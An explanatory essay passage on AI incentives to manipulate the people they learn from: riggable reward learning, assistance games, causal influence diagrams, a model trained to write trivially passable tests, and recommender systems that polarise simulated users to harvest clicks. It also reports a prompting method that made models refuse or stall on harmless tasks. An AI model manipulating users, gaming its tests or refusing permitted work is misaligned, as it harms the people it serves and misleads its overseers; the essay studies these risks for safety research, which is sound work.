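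Armstrong had argued in the post that nearly everything depends on the assumptions that connect what people do to what they want, and little on the starting probabilities. Armstrong's follow-up, *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, gives the example of someone who keeps returning to a restaurant for the Sichuan hot pot. They probably like it, but if they owe money to the mobster who owns the place, their visits are not much evidence of what they like. A common assumption is that people know their own reward function and pursue it more or less rationally. Armstrong thought that an AI using that assumption could find it optimal to drug someone with heroin, because the person would then ask for more and the AI would conclude that they like it.

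Shah replied that this depends on how the agent is built. In one design, an estimator infers preferences by a fixed rule, and a separate actor earns reward according to the estimator's conclusions. If the actor knows something that the estimator doesn't, it can profit by tricking it. Shah agreed that this design leads to rigging. In the other design, a single system does both jobs and maximises expected reward under its original probabilities:

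$$\sum_R P(R) \sum_h P(h \mid \pi, R)\, R(h).$$

Here $P(R)$ is fixed before the agent acts, so no policy can shift weight from a difficult reward function to an easy one. A policy that is worse under every reward function also has a lower weighted total, which rules out sacrificing reward with certainty. Such an agent would gain nothing by throwing away Alice's bananas. It knows she would then eat an apple whichever fruit she preferred, so her eating it would not be evidence of her preference.

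Shah did not claim that such an agent would be right about people. It might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, misread the result and keep supplying the drug. The agent would then have a mistaken model of people, but it would not be planning to corrupt its own evidence.

Armstrong agreed that an AI can't rig the learning process if the probabilities concern something it truly can't influence, but replied that many processes only appear to meet this condition. For example, an AI might start at 50-50 between cake and death, and update on what the programmer says. This process has a prior and an update rule, but the AI can rig it by influencing what the programmer will say tomorrow, even if what the programmer wants now is a fixed fact. The programmer's answer is then like the coin in *Learning and manipulating learning*, which the agent can turn to heads itself.

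According to the follow-up post, even a fixed reward function can produce the same behaviour as rigging. Suppose a person's true reward function is "cake if I say cake, death if I say death". An AI that is certain of this has nothing left to learn about the reward function, but it will still try to get the person to give whichever answer is easier to satisfy. People do have conditional preferences, such as wanting food when they are hungry but not when they are full. A patient may want an operation only if they have consented to it, which gives an AI that expects the operation to help a reason to talk them into consenting.

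An example with heroin shows how an agent could arrive at such a reward function by correct updating. Suppose the AI learns that most people refuse heroin if asked beforehand, but accept it if asked after being given some. If it assumes that people know and state their own preferences, it needs a reward function that fits both answers, such as "no heroin if you ask first, heroin if you force it on me first". Forcing heroin on people would then be the best policy for both the estimator and the actor, with neither tricking the other. Armstrong pointed out that a less principled system might do better, because it could refuse to draw conclusions from anything done to people without their consent. Once a Bayesian agent can predict what people would say after being given heroin, it has to account for that answer, even if it never gives anyone the drug.

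Charlie Steiner, another commenter, thought that this confused watching people with cooperating with them. A person who knows that the AI is trying to learn can help it, for instance by saying in advance that they don't want heroin. Armstrong agreed that this made the cooperative version slightly safer. But an AI that can predict everything a person would say in every circumstance no longer needs to hear it, and must again rely on its assumptions about what the words imply.

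Armstrong and Shah ended up closer than they began. Armstrong added a note to the follow-up saying that he had misunderstood Shah's point. Shah agreed that assuming people are rational would give strange and probably unsafe results, and classed the heroin case as a bad reward function, which is a different fault from a rigged learning process. The distinction matters for testing because the procedure for detecting riggability would pass the heroin agent, as it passed Holtman's agent that drugs its teacher to make them smile.

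### What this secures for assistance games

Shah's objection concerned *assistance games*, in which a person and an AI assistant share one reward function that only the person knows at the start, and the assistant has to learn it from what the person does. It shows that an optimal assistant will not rig its learning, as judged by the probabilities built into the game. That is an advantage over training on human approval, where a system can gain by fooling the people who rate it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that the assistant has nothing to gain from deception, because its score depends on the hidden goal and not on the person's feedback.

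They also showed that the approach can work beyond toy problems. Their assistant helps people build houses in Minecraft without seeing the design, which is one of more than $10^{400}$ possibilities. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. The goal in this game is a fixed fact, because the program selects the house before play begins and the assistant cannot change it.

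The guarantee depends on how the assistant is rewarded. In one variant, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own moves to make learning easier. They warned that this was no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

The assistant also needs a model of how people behave, and Armstrong's worry about assumptions applies to that model too. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models with the recorded moves of real players copying a house from a blueprint. The model built to approximate noisy rationality, the standard assumption, predicted the moves worst, with an error score of 12.23. The best model, which imitated recorded play, scored 1.89. If the standard assumption fits people this poorly in such a simple task, it is unlikely to hold when an AI is working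 out what they want from life.

The guarantee also doesn't cover preferences that the assistant can change. Shah noted that a person in such a game can't start out not wanting heroin and come to want it during the game, though real people might. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences differ from round to round, but the whole sequence must be fixed before the first round. This allows for tastes that drift on their own, but not for tastes that change because of what the assistant does.

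An assistant can have reason to control what a person sees even when both share a fixed reward function. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a user choosing between two computers for a job. The user cares a lot about whether a machine is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand. Both available machines are the ordinary kind, so if the assistant displayed them accurately, the user's choice would reveal only a brand preference. The assistant therefore makes one of them look like a graphics machine, so that it can learn more accurately what the user wants and use that for the next booking.

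Human error can also give an assistant a reason to withhold information. Suppose a user has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth nothing, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. The full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so a user who reads the manual will sometimes choose the worse setting when the better one is worth only 1 point. At one level of error, the user averages about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual, so an assistant that wants the best for the user withholds the manual.

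Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world. They proved that the assistant never needs to interfere if the user acts optimally and the two can exchange messages freely. They point out that in practice, messages take time and effort, and people and assistants will sometimes misunderstand each other.

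## How to find the incentive in a causal diagram

The riggability test checks only the agent's reward function, so it passes both the agent that drugs its teacher to make them smile and the news feed that changes its readers to get more clicks. A causal influence diagram, which maps how the agent's decision affects its goal, can catch both. Designers can use the diagram to see which parts of the world the agent might gain by changing, without knowing any probabilities.

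### From diagram to verdict

One of the main examples in *Agent Incentives* is an algorithm that recommends posts to a user. Its designers want it to get clicks by suiting the user's interests. They don't want it to use polarising posts to make the user click more predictably. The check goes as follows:

1. Write down the decision. Here it is which posts to show.
2. Write down the goal, meaning whatever earns the system reward, even if the designers hope for something else. Here it is clicks.
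3. List the other variables that matter, including any that the agent should leave alone. If the agent might change something, list it both before and after. The user's opinions therefore appear twice, as original opinions and influenced opinions. The system's model of those opinions is a separate variable.
4. Draw an arrow from each variable to everything it directly affects.
5. Draw a dotted arrow, called an information link, to the decision from everything the agent can observe when it decides.
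6. Follow the arrows forward from the decision. The agent may have an incentive to change any variable that lies on a route from the decision to the goal.

The arrows must never form a loop, which is another reason to list the opinions twice. The recommender has these:

| From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Model of opinions | The system infers the model from the user |
| Model of opinions | Posts (dotted) | The system consults the model when it chooses |
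| Original opinions | Influenced opinions | People keep much of what they already thought |
| Posts | Influenced opinions | Reading changes people's minds |
| Posts | Clicks | Some posts attract more clicks than others |
| Influenced opinions | Clicks | People click on what interests them by then |

One route runs from posts through influenced opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change the user's opinions to get more clicks. *Agent Incentives* suggests that an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict, so the system could raise its click rate by introducing posts that stir strong emotions. No route from the posts passes through the original opinions, because the user formed those before seeing any posts.

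The same check catches the agent with the drug, since a route runs from the injection through the teacher to the smiles.

### What a path proves

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its decision can affect the variable and the variable is a means to reward. The exact definition needs more than a graph, so it uses a structural causal influence model, which adds a function for every variable except the decision. Each function calculates its variable's value from the variables with arrows into it and a random background factor. The model also includes probabilities for the background factors, which must be independent of one another. Once the agent chooses a policy, which supplies the decision's function, the model determines how likely every outcome is and what would have happened if something had been different.

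Let $U$ be the agent's total reward, $X$ the variable in question and $d$ some alternative decision. Write $X_d$ for the value that $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$. Then $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the agent would get if $X$ alone took that value, while its real decision kept all its other effects. There is an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if, in some situation the agent could observe and for every optimal policy, some $d$ gives

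$$E[U_{X_d}] \neq E[U].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the recommender chooses between a political post and an apolitical one. The political post always agitates the user, and the apolitical one leaves them calm. The expected clicks are:

| | Calm user | Agitated user |
|---|---|---|
| Political post | 2 | 6 |
| Apolitical post | 4 | 3 |

The best policy is to show the political post, which agitates the user and gets 6 clicks, while the apolitical post leaves the user calm and gets 4. If the political post were shown but the user's state of mind were what it would have been after the apolitical one, the post would get only 2 clicks. Because this changes the number of clicks, there is an incentive to control the user's state of mind. The effect on the user's state of mind is the only reason to show the political post, since calm users click on it less than on the apolitical one.

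Now suppose that calm users also click on the political post 6 times. The system still shows it and users still end up agitated, but the agitation no longer increases clicks, so there is no instrumental control incentive. The definition leaves out side effects, however harmful, so a designer who worries about them has to look for them separately.

*Agent Incentives* proves that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$ exactly when a directed path, one whose arrows all point forward, runs from the decision through $X$ to the goal. If there is no such path, either the decision can't affect $X$ or $X$ can't affect the reward, so the two sides of the formula are equal. If there is a path, some choice of functions creates the incentive. For example, suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, each later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are zero. The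 agent chooses 1 and earns 1, but it would earn nothing if $X$ had the value that follows from choosing 0.

### Information, response and control

Three other concepts describe what an agent would like to know, what it reacts to and what it would like to control. Each has its own graphical criterion:

| Concept | Meaning | What to look for in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | The agent could earn more if it observed $X$ before deciding | With a link from $X$ to the decision added, $X$ carries information about a goal the decision affects, beyond what the decision and the agent's other observations reveal |
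| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, some change to $X$ would change the decision | A directed path from $X$ to the decision, after deleting useless information links |
| Value of control | The agent could earn more if it could also set how $X$ behaves | A directed path from $X$ to the goal, after deleting useless information links |
| Instrumental control incentive | The decision affects the reward by way of $X$ | A directed path from the decision through $X$ to the goal |

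Value of information applies only to variables that the decision doesn't affect, since an agent can't base a decision on its consequences.

D-separation is a test for whether one variable carries information about another. Information can travel along arrows in either direction, but a variable whose value is known blocks it. The rule is reversed where two arrows point into the same variable. Information passes through that variable only if someone knows its value, or the value of something it affects. For example, a burglar and an earthquake can both set off an alarm. Learning about one normally reveals nothing about the other, but once someone knows that the alarm rang, news of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely.

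*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat to become fitter. The system can't measure physical activity directly. It sees a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. Physical activity and the step count both have value of information. The distance estimate has none, because it adds no information beyond the step count, so a designer can delete its link to the decision. No path then leads from the estimate to the person's fitness, so the system would gain nothing by controlling the estimate. It would gain from controlling the tracker's firmware, because better firmware would make the step count more accurate and improve the recommendations.

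Value of information is easy to confuse with a response incentive. *Agent Incentives* describes a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school. Race affects which school applicants attend, and the school affects their grades. There is a response incentive on race, because a change of race could change the school and therefore the prediction. But race has no value of information, because it doesn't improve the prediction once the predictor has the school. If the university hides the school from the predictor, the prediction no longer responds to race, so the response incentive disappears. Race then has value of information, because observing it would improve the prediction.

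For the recommender, the criteria allow the following:

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model of opinions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Influenced opinions | Does not apply | No | Yes | Yes |

A system that serves people has to respond to what they want, so the response incentive on the original opinions is desirable. The last entry in the table is the problem for designers.

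### Why the 2019 definition overstated the problem

The 2019 paper had no separate concept of an instrumental control incentive. It used "intervention incentive" for what the table calls value of control, which exists whenever an agent would benefit from being able to set a variable, even if it has no way to do so. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected that this includes things an agent can't bring about. For example, a chess program would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent resigning immediately. The recommender would also have one on the original opinions, although no post can change them.

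Carey and colleagues therefore required the path to start at the agent's decision, and called this a control incentive. *Agent Incentives* adopted the concept in 2021 under its present name. The companion concept, "observation incentive", had a similar fault. By its definition, a pilot would have an incentive to observe the plane's altitude even if the altimeter were broken beyond repair. The response incentive fixes this by requiring a path from the variable to the decision.

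A question-answering system shows the difference. Suppose the system earns reward when its predictions come true. If investors trust it, a prediction that a company will go bankrupt may frighten them into causing the bankruptcy. In the diagram, a path runs from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. Armstrong proposed tossing a coin after each question to prevent this. On heads, people read the answer, but the state of the world no longer affects the reward because the system gets zero whatever happens. On tails, nobody reads the answer, so it can't affect the world, and the system gets its reward once the truth is known. Under the 2019 definition, there is still an intervention incentive on tails, because the system would benefit from controlling events if it could. Under the newer definition, there is no incentive to control events in either case.

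Value of control still shows a designer which variables need protection, even when the diagram gives the agent no way to influence them. Everitt and colleagues were aware that an agent may be unable to reach a valuable variable, and compared this to people wishing that gravity were weaker. But a diagram only approximates reality, and a capable agent may find an arrow that its designer left out. For example, a bug in Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code through the right sequence of moves, and an agent could in principle use it to rewrite its score.

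### Diagrams of riggable and uninfluenceable learners

The path test also applies to an agent that is learning its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues draw a learner of the general kind with the agent's policy as the decision. The policy affects the history, and the history determines the reward function:

$$\text{policy} \to \text{history} \to \text{reward function} \to \text{reward}$$

Arrows also run from the environment to the history and from the history directly to the reward, because the reward function scores what happened. The reward function lies between the decision and the goal, so the agent may have an incentive to control it.

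In the diagram of an uninfluenceable learner, the environment determines the reward function:

$$\text{environment} \to \text{reward function} \to \text{reward} \leftarrow \text{history} \leftarrow \text{policy}$$

An arrow still runs from the environment to the history, but no directed path leads from the policy to the reward function, so the agent can't gain by changing that function.

The path test flags the chess player that swaps its reward functions and then loses on purpose, even though the expectation test passes it. A path runs from the policy, through the reward function that results from the swap and the coin, to the point the agent earns. The incentive is real, because the agent would earn 0 points instead of 1 if it lost the same game under the unswapped reward function. The path test catches this because it checks whether the policy can affect the reward function in any single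 case, not only on average.

This makes the path test stricter, and it can raise false alarms. In the example where the child's parents agree about its career, a designer might draw an arrow from the answer the child hears to its reward function. The diagram then has a path from the question through the reward function to the reward, but the child can't gain anything along it because asking the other parent would never change the answer. The path disappears if the designer instead draws the reward function as an effect of the parents' shared opinion.

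An uninfluenceable learner can still have a reason to interfere with people. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues draw such a learner in more detail, with separate variables for what the user says at each step and what the agent does next. Every directed path from the user's words to the reward passes through the agent's later actions. The agent can therefore gain from influencing those words only by making them more informative about what the user wants. This assumes that the words don't otherwise affect the world or the reward, and that the agent learns nothing else useful from them. More information is usually good, but Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcibly interrogate the user to get it.

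### What can go wrong with a diagram

If the diagram's arrows are wrong, the verdict may be wrong too, and data about the system's behaviour may not reveal the mistake. An appendix to *Agent Incentives* compares two diagrams of the same situation. In the first, the decision affects $X$, which affects the goal. The second leaves out the arrow from $X$ to the goal. Both can give identical probabilities for every policy the agent might follow, but only the first allows an instrumental control incentive on $X$.

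Suppose a recommender's logs show that political posts agitate users and get more clicks. The agitation may cause the clicks, or the posts may cause both separately, and the logs could look the same either way. To find out, someone would have to change how agitated users are without changing the posts. *Agent Incentives* points out that a designer often knows the causal relationships from having built the agent and chosen its objective. That helps with what the system observes and what earns it reward, but much less with how posts affect people, which is the arrow that matters most here.

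A missing path can also be misleading if one variable is a proxy for another. Carey and colleagues consider a recommender that is rewarded for the clicks a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. No path to reward runs through the influenced opinions any more. But if the model learned from people who had read many posts in a row, its predictions may already include the effect of changed opinions. The recommender would then favour the same polarising posts as before, even though the diagram shows no incentive to influence opinions.

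Even when the arrows are right, a path shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state gains nothing by changing that function, even though the diagram has a path through it. The diagram also can't show which of two incentives is stronger. To find out whether an incentive exists or how strong it is, a designer needs the functions and probabilities, or at least good estimates of them.

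The basic theorems also cover only one decision. A diagram can treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, as the diagrams of the two learners do, but this hides the step at which the interference happens. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces diagrams with several decision-makers back to work by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, and describes how later researchers combined them with structural causal models to make "structural causal games". Causal relationships that change over time are still awkward to draw.

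### Applying the diagrams to language models

Since 2025, researchers have used these diagrams to compare ways of training language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) analyses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards over a series of steps. In ordinary training, each action can raise the rewards for later steps. The diagram therefore contains paths through every later state and reward, and the model may have an incentive to control all of them. The MONA method instead trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be later, not on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues proved that this limits the model's control incentives to the current step.

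In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, had to write tests for a program and then write the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. Under MONA, it scored lower on the training reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate high-quality tests. Even under MONA, one path remains from the action through the overseer's approval to the reward, so the model still has an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well.

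A diagram of the training may not show what the trained model pursues. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, consider a model that answers questions about the weather. Its developers can see measurements such as temperature and rainfall, but not whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, and the developers grade the answers using what they can see, so no arrow runs directly from sunshine to the grade. A model can earn full marks either by reporting what it believes or by predicting which answer the developers would judge to be true. Friedl and colleagues proved that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest model, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

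Other researchers have had language models draw the diagrams themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a model builds a diagram of its task with PyCID, an open-source library, consults it before each action, and can add to it as it learns more. On a benchmark of harmful coding tasks, GPT-4o refused 47% of the time with this method, 31% with a prompt that told it to put safety first, and 18% with a basic prompt. Some models also completed up to 14% fewer harmless phone tasks, mostly because they stopped to ask permission before reading text messages. The software checks each diagram for loops and disconnected parts, but it can't check whether the arrows are correct. The results therefore show that drawing a diagram makes a model more cautious, but they don't show that the model has found its own incentives.

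Experiments are needed to find out whether a model acts on an incentive, and the logic of the path test can help in designing them. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a language model comes across a permitted shortcut while doing a task. The shortcut is useful in one version of the task and useless in another. The model can take it in both, so comparing how often it does so shows whether usefulness affects its choice. In the causal diagram, the useless version keeps the arrow from the decision to the shortcut but removes the one from the shortcut to the goal.

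The benchmark's designers also put most of the incentive into the environment, through features such as deadlines, logs and blocked official routes, and little into the prompt. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) suggests that this matters. Incentives built into a bargaining task and a committee task changed what leading models did. Incentives that were only stated in the prompt had little apparent effect, including in an email-sorting task for which the researchers had registered that prediction in advance. A tester who only tells a model that it will gain from steering someone may therefore see no steering, and learn little about what the model would do if steering actually helped it.

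## Recommender systems that change the tastes they predict

A recommender system shows people posts, videos or products and learns from what they click. If its recommendations also change what people like, they create a feedback loop, because the changed preferences affect the clicks that engineers use to train the next version of the system.

Such a loop can change behaviour even if the system isn't rewarded for the change. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated an online shop using about a million Amazon purchases by 2,191 people. For each purchase, a simulated customer either took something from the recommended list or chose independently, and the researchers periodically retrained the recommender on the results. Individual customers ended up buying a wider range of items, but purchases across all customers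 became concentrated on fewer popular ones. The recommenders only predicted purchases from past data and were not rewarded for causing these shifts. Evidence that people's behaviour drifts is therefore not enough to show that a system is steering them.

### Incentives that training hides

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike named the general phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift, meaning that an algorithm changes the distribution of its own inputs. On a news site, readers may change their interests, or some may leave while others visit more often. The site can therefore make clicks easier to predict without changing anyone's interests, by driving away the readers whose clicks it predicts badly. The shift can also be good, as when a collision alarm changes its own data by preventing crashes.

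A learner has an incentive to behave in some way if doing so would improve its performance, but it may never discover this. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive *revealed* if the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance, given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* an incentive if it actually behaves that way. A recommender that learns only from the next click gets no signal about how today's article affects tomorrow's visitors, so its incentive to drive readers away is hidden. A change to its training that looks harmless can reveal that incentive.

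Krueger and colleagues studied the effect of adding an outer loop to training. In the inner loop, a learner adjusts itself after each prediction or action. The outer loop compares several learners after a number of steps and selects which to keep. For the outer loop, the researchers mostly used population-based training, which replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly varies settings such as how fast they learn. The inner loop still trains each learner only on its immediate reward, but the outer loop also favours any learner whose earlier behaviour happened to make later rewards easier to get.

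### The unit tests

Krueger and colleagues wanted situations so simple that a learner would certainly act on any incentive revealed to it. They called these "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on software. In one of them, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did on the previous turn:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
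|---|---|---|
| Defected last turn | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last turn | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward than cooperating on the current turn but reduces the next turn's reward by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 a turn, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The designers want an agent that considers only its current reward, so it should defect. Cooperating, despite its friendlier name, corresponds here to giving up a click today to change the user so that clicks are easier to get tomorrow.

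Learners almost always passed without an outer loop but often failed with population-based training, especially when there were many learners and the outer loop compared them frequently. Some failed even when the loop compared them after every turn, so its longer time horizon can't be the whole explanation. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation between turns. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last turn too, so it is collecting the bonus when the loop compares agents.

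They tested the two explanations separately. A different outer loop, which added up rewards over a period, produced failures only when that period was longer than one turn. Q-learning with no outer loop, set to ignore future rewards, ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. That failure occurred only from a contrived start, in which the agent was given a false memory of defecting and getting a bad result, and began as if it had just cooperated. From an ordinary start, it always learned to defect. Still, the experiment shows that setting a learner to ignore future rewards doesn't guarantee that it will behave that way.

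The other unit test is a simple prediction task. A program guesses two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one, the other varies less on the next turn and becomes easier to predict. Here too, the ordinary learner passed, but adding an outer loop often made it fail.

The proposed remedy is *context swapping*. Several learners work in separate copies of the same environment and move to a different copy after each turn. If a learner gives up immediate reward, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so the first learner gains no advantage in the outer loop's comparison. In both tests, context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a group of only ten learners compared every turn, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. None of the Q-learning runs failed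 with context swapping.

### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. On each turn a user arrives, with loyal types arriving most often. A small neural network predicts which article the user will click, and the site puts one article at the top. The user's interest in the top article's topic then always rises, and their loyalty to the site changes according to how interested in that topic they already were. The outer loop compares 20 learners every ten turns and keeps the most accurate.

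With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. After a few hundred turns, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience. Interests also drifted without the outer loop, because drift is part of the rules.

Accuracy alone might increase drift, so the researchers also compared learners at equal accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, learners with the outer loop caused more drift than those without it, but at low accuracy they caused less. Apparently only fairly strong learners responded to the incentive.

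Context swapping did not work here. It made no significant difference to the drift under population-based training, and without such training it mainly hampered learning. As the users in each copy of the site change, the copies grow apart, and what suits one audience may not suit the next. The drift results also depended on the settings, holding when the site started with an even mix of users and that mix changed faster than people's interests did. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation "an extremely crude representation of reality".

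A company that tests several versions of its recommender and keeps the one people use most after a month is also running an outer loop. Even if each version learns only from immediate clicks, the company will favour any version that makes users easier to retain. This selection may be too weak to matter, because population-based training in the unit tests needed large populations and frequent comparisons to produce failures, and the company compares only a few versions once a month.

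### User tampering

The incentive is easier to find if the system learns by maximising engagement over a long period, because its objective then explicitly includes later clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) studied recommenders of this kind in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They call it "user tampering" when a system changes a user's preferences as a means of increasing later engagement.

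Kasirzadeh and Evans start their causal diagram with the system's recommendations, its record of the user's clicks, and its reward. Suppose Alice and Bob have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she likes politics and Bob because his friends are in the photos. The system has identical records for them, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. To represent this difference, Kasirzadeh and Evans add the user's hidden opinions to the diagram. The user's opinions affect clicks, and recommendations can change those opinions. Like the recommender diagram from *Agent Incentives*, the expanded diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. The reward function never changes, since a click is always worth the same, so most remedies for reward tampering don't transfer to this problem.

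They define two conditions:

- User tampering is *learnable* if the system can influence the user's hidden opinions and some such influence would raise its expected reward.
- A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

The definition of exploitation compares two policies, so side effects don't count as exploitation. If a system shows Alice politics because she clicks on it, and she becomes more political, the system isn't exploiting her as long as it would have shown her the same articles anyway. But the definition treats any difference between the policies as exploitation, even a harmless one, such as holding back gruesome posts because they put people off news. Training is also partly random, so the two policies can differ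 by chance. And the comparison requires training the system again with the effect of recommendations on preferences switched off, which is possible only in a simulation.

### Profile, polarise, harvest

In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system recommends 30 political articles to a user, one at a time, and earns a point for each click. Each article comes from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The five simulated users start with these chances of clicking:

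| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

When a left-wing user receives a right-wing article, their chance of clicking on left-wing articles rises by a random factor, up to a maximum of 75%. The same happens in reverse for right-wing users, and centrists don't change. The system sees only how many articles it has recommended from each source and how many the user clicked. It learned by simple Q-learning, which is guaranteed to approach the best policy if training continues long enough. The deep-learning version used in industry has no such guarantee, so it might have settled on a harmless policy even if tampering earned more reward.

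For left-wing users, the system learned a strategy with three stages:

1. For about the first quarter of the session, it recommended mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and the responses showed what kind of user it had.
2. For the second quarter, it recommended mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked.
3. For the second half, it recommended mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often.

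Right-wing users got the mirror image, while centrists mostly got centrist articles. The same three stages appeared with four users who were not part of the training.

Changing the user's tastes can increase total clicks. Suppose, for illustration, that each right-wing article multiplies the strong-left user's chance of clicking on left-wing ones by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles get 12 clicks on average. If the system first shows seven right-wing articles, those get only 0.7 clicks, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the 75% limit. The remaining 23 articles, all left-wing, then get 17.25 clicks, for a total of about 18. With only ten recommendations, the best plan of this kind gets 4.07 clicks instead of 4, so the strategy needs a longer run to make much difference.

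Kasirzadeh and Evans convincingly infer exploitation from the pattern of recommendations. If opinions were fixed, there would be no good reason for a system that had identified a user as left-wing to spend a quarter of the session recommending right-wing articles.

The paper's claim that a safer policy earns about as much is less well supported. The comparison policy chose sources at random for ten turns, then kept to the one with the most clicks per article. It earned a similar total, but about a third of its random articles would have come from the opposing side, and these would also have polarised the user. With the invented factor, three such articles would raise the strong-left user's chance of clicking from 40% to 53%.

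In a master's thesis that builds on this work, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) trained agents with rewards designed to encourage manipulation. Sparr presents this as a possible future misuse and does not try to prove that it is happening.

### Does opposing content backfire?

The polarising stage works only because the simulation assumes that opposing content strengthens users' existing views. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption mainly on a 2018 paper by Christopher Bail and colleagues. According to *Tu crois que c'est vrai ?* (2025), a French-language work on responses to fake news, the paper's experiment involved 1,652 people in the United States. Participants followed a Twitter bot that retweeted accounts from the other political side, and their existing attitudes grew stronger.

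Later evidence mostly points the other way. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or to one of five alternatives, delivered through a browser extension for six months around the 2024 US election. One alternative, which added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum, reduced affective polarisation (the tendency to feel warmly about one's own party and coldly about the other) by 0.044 standard deviations. In an earlier experiment that it cites, people subscribed to news outlets that opposed their views, and polarisation fell by about one point on a 100-point scale.

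Two other results give no sign of a backfire. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) found that the algorithm showed Democrats more conservative content than a chronological feed did. Their views hardly changed, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that polarised attitudes also did not change when researchers reduced the number of like-minded sources in Facebook feeds, which might be expected to polarise people if opposing content does.

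None of these experiments directly tests the simulation's rule, which concerns clicks on articles from a person's own side. The experiments measured feelings and views instead. Credible news may also provoke people less than a stream of partisan tweets. But the experiments offer no support for a general backfire effect strong enough to raise someone's click rate from 40% to 75% in one session.

An incentive to steer people doesn't require this particular effect. The simulated news site assumes nearly the opposite, that seeing a topic makes people like it more. Under that rule, right-wing articles would make left-wing users more interested in right-wing articles, and the three-stage strategy would fail. The system could still gain by strengthening whichever interests are easiest to predict. The simulations show that a learner can find a way of influencing users that its programmers built into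 the simulation, but we need data from people to learn which kinds of influence work on them.

Neither simulation lets users notice that they are changing and pull back. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who click less each time they find their opinion has moved too far from where it started. If the recommendations and their friends' opinions remain far enough from that starting point, these users eventually stop clicking almost entirely. A platform that earns money from clicks would then lose revenue by pushing them. The model assumes that people can tell how far their opinions have moved, which seems doubtful if the change is slow.

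### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

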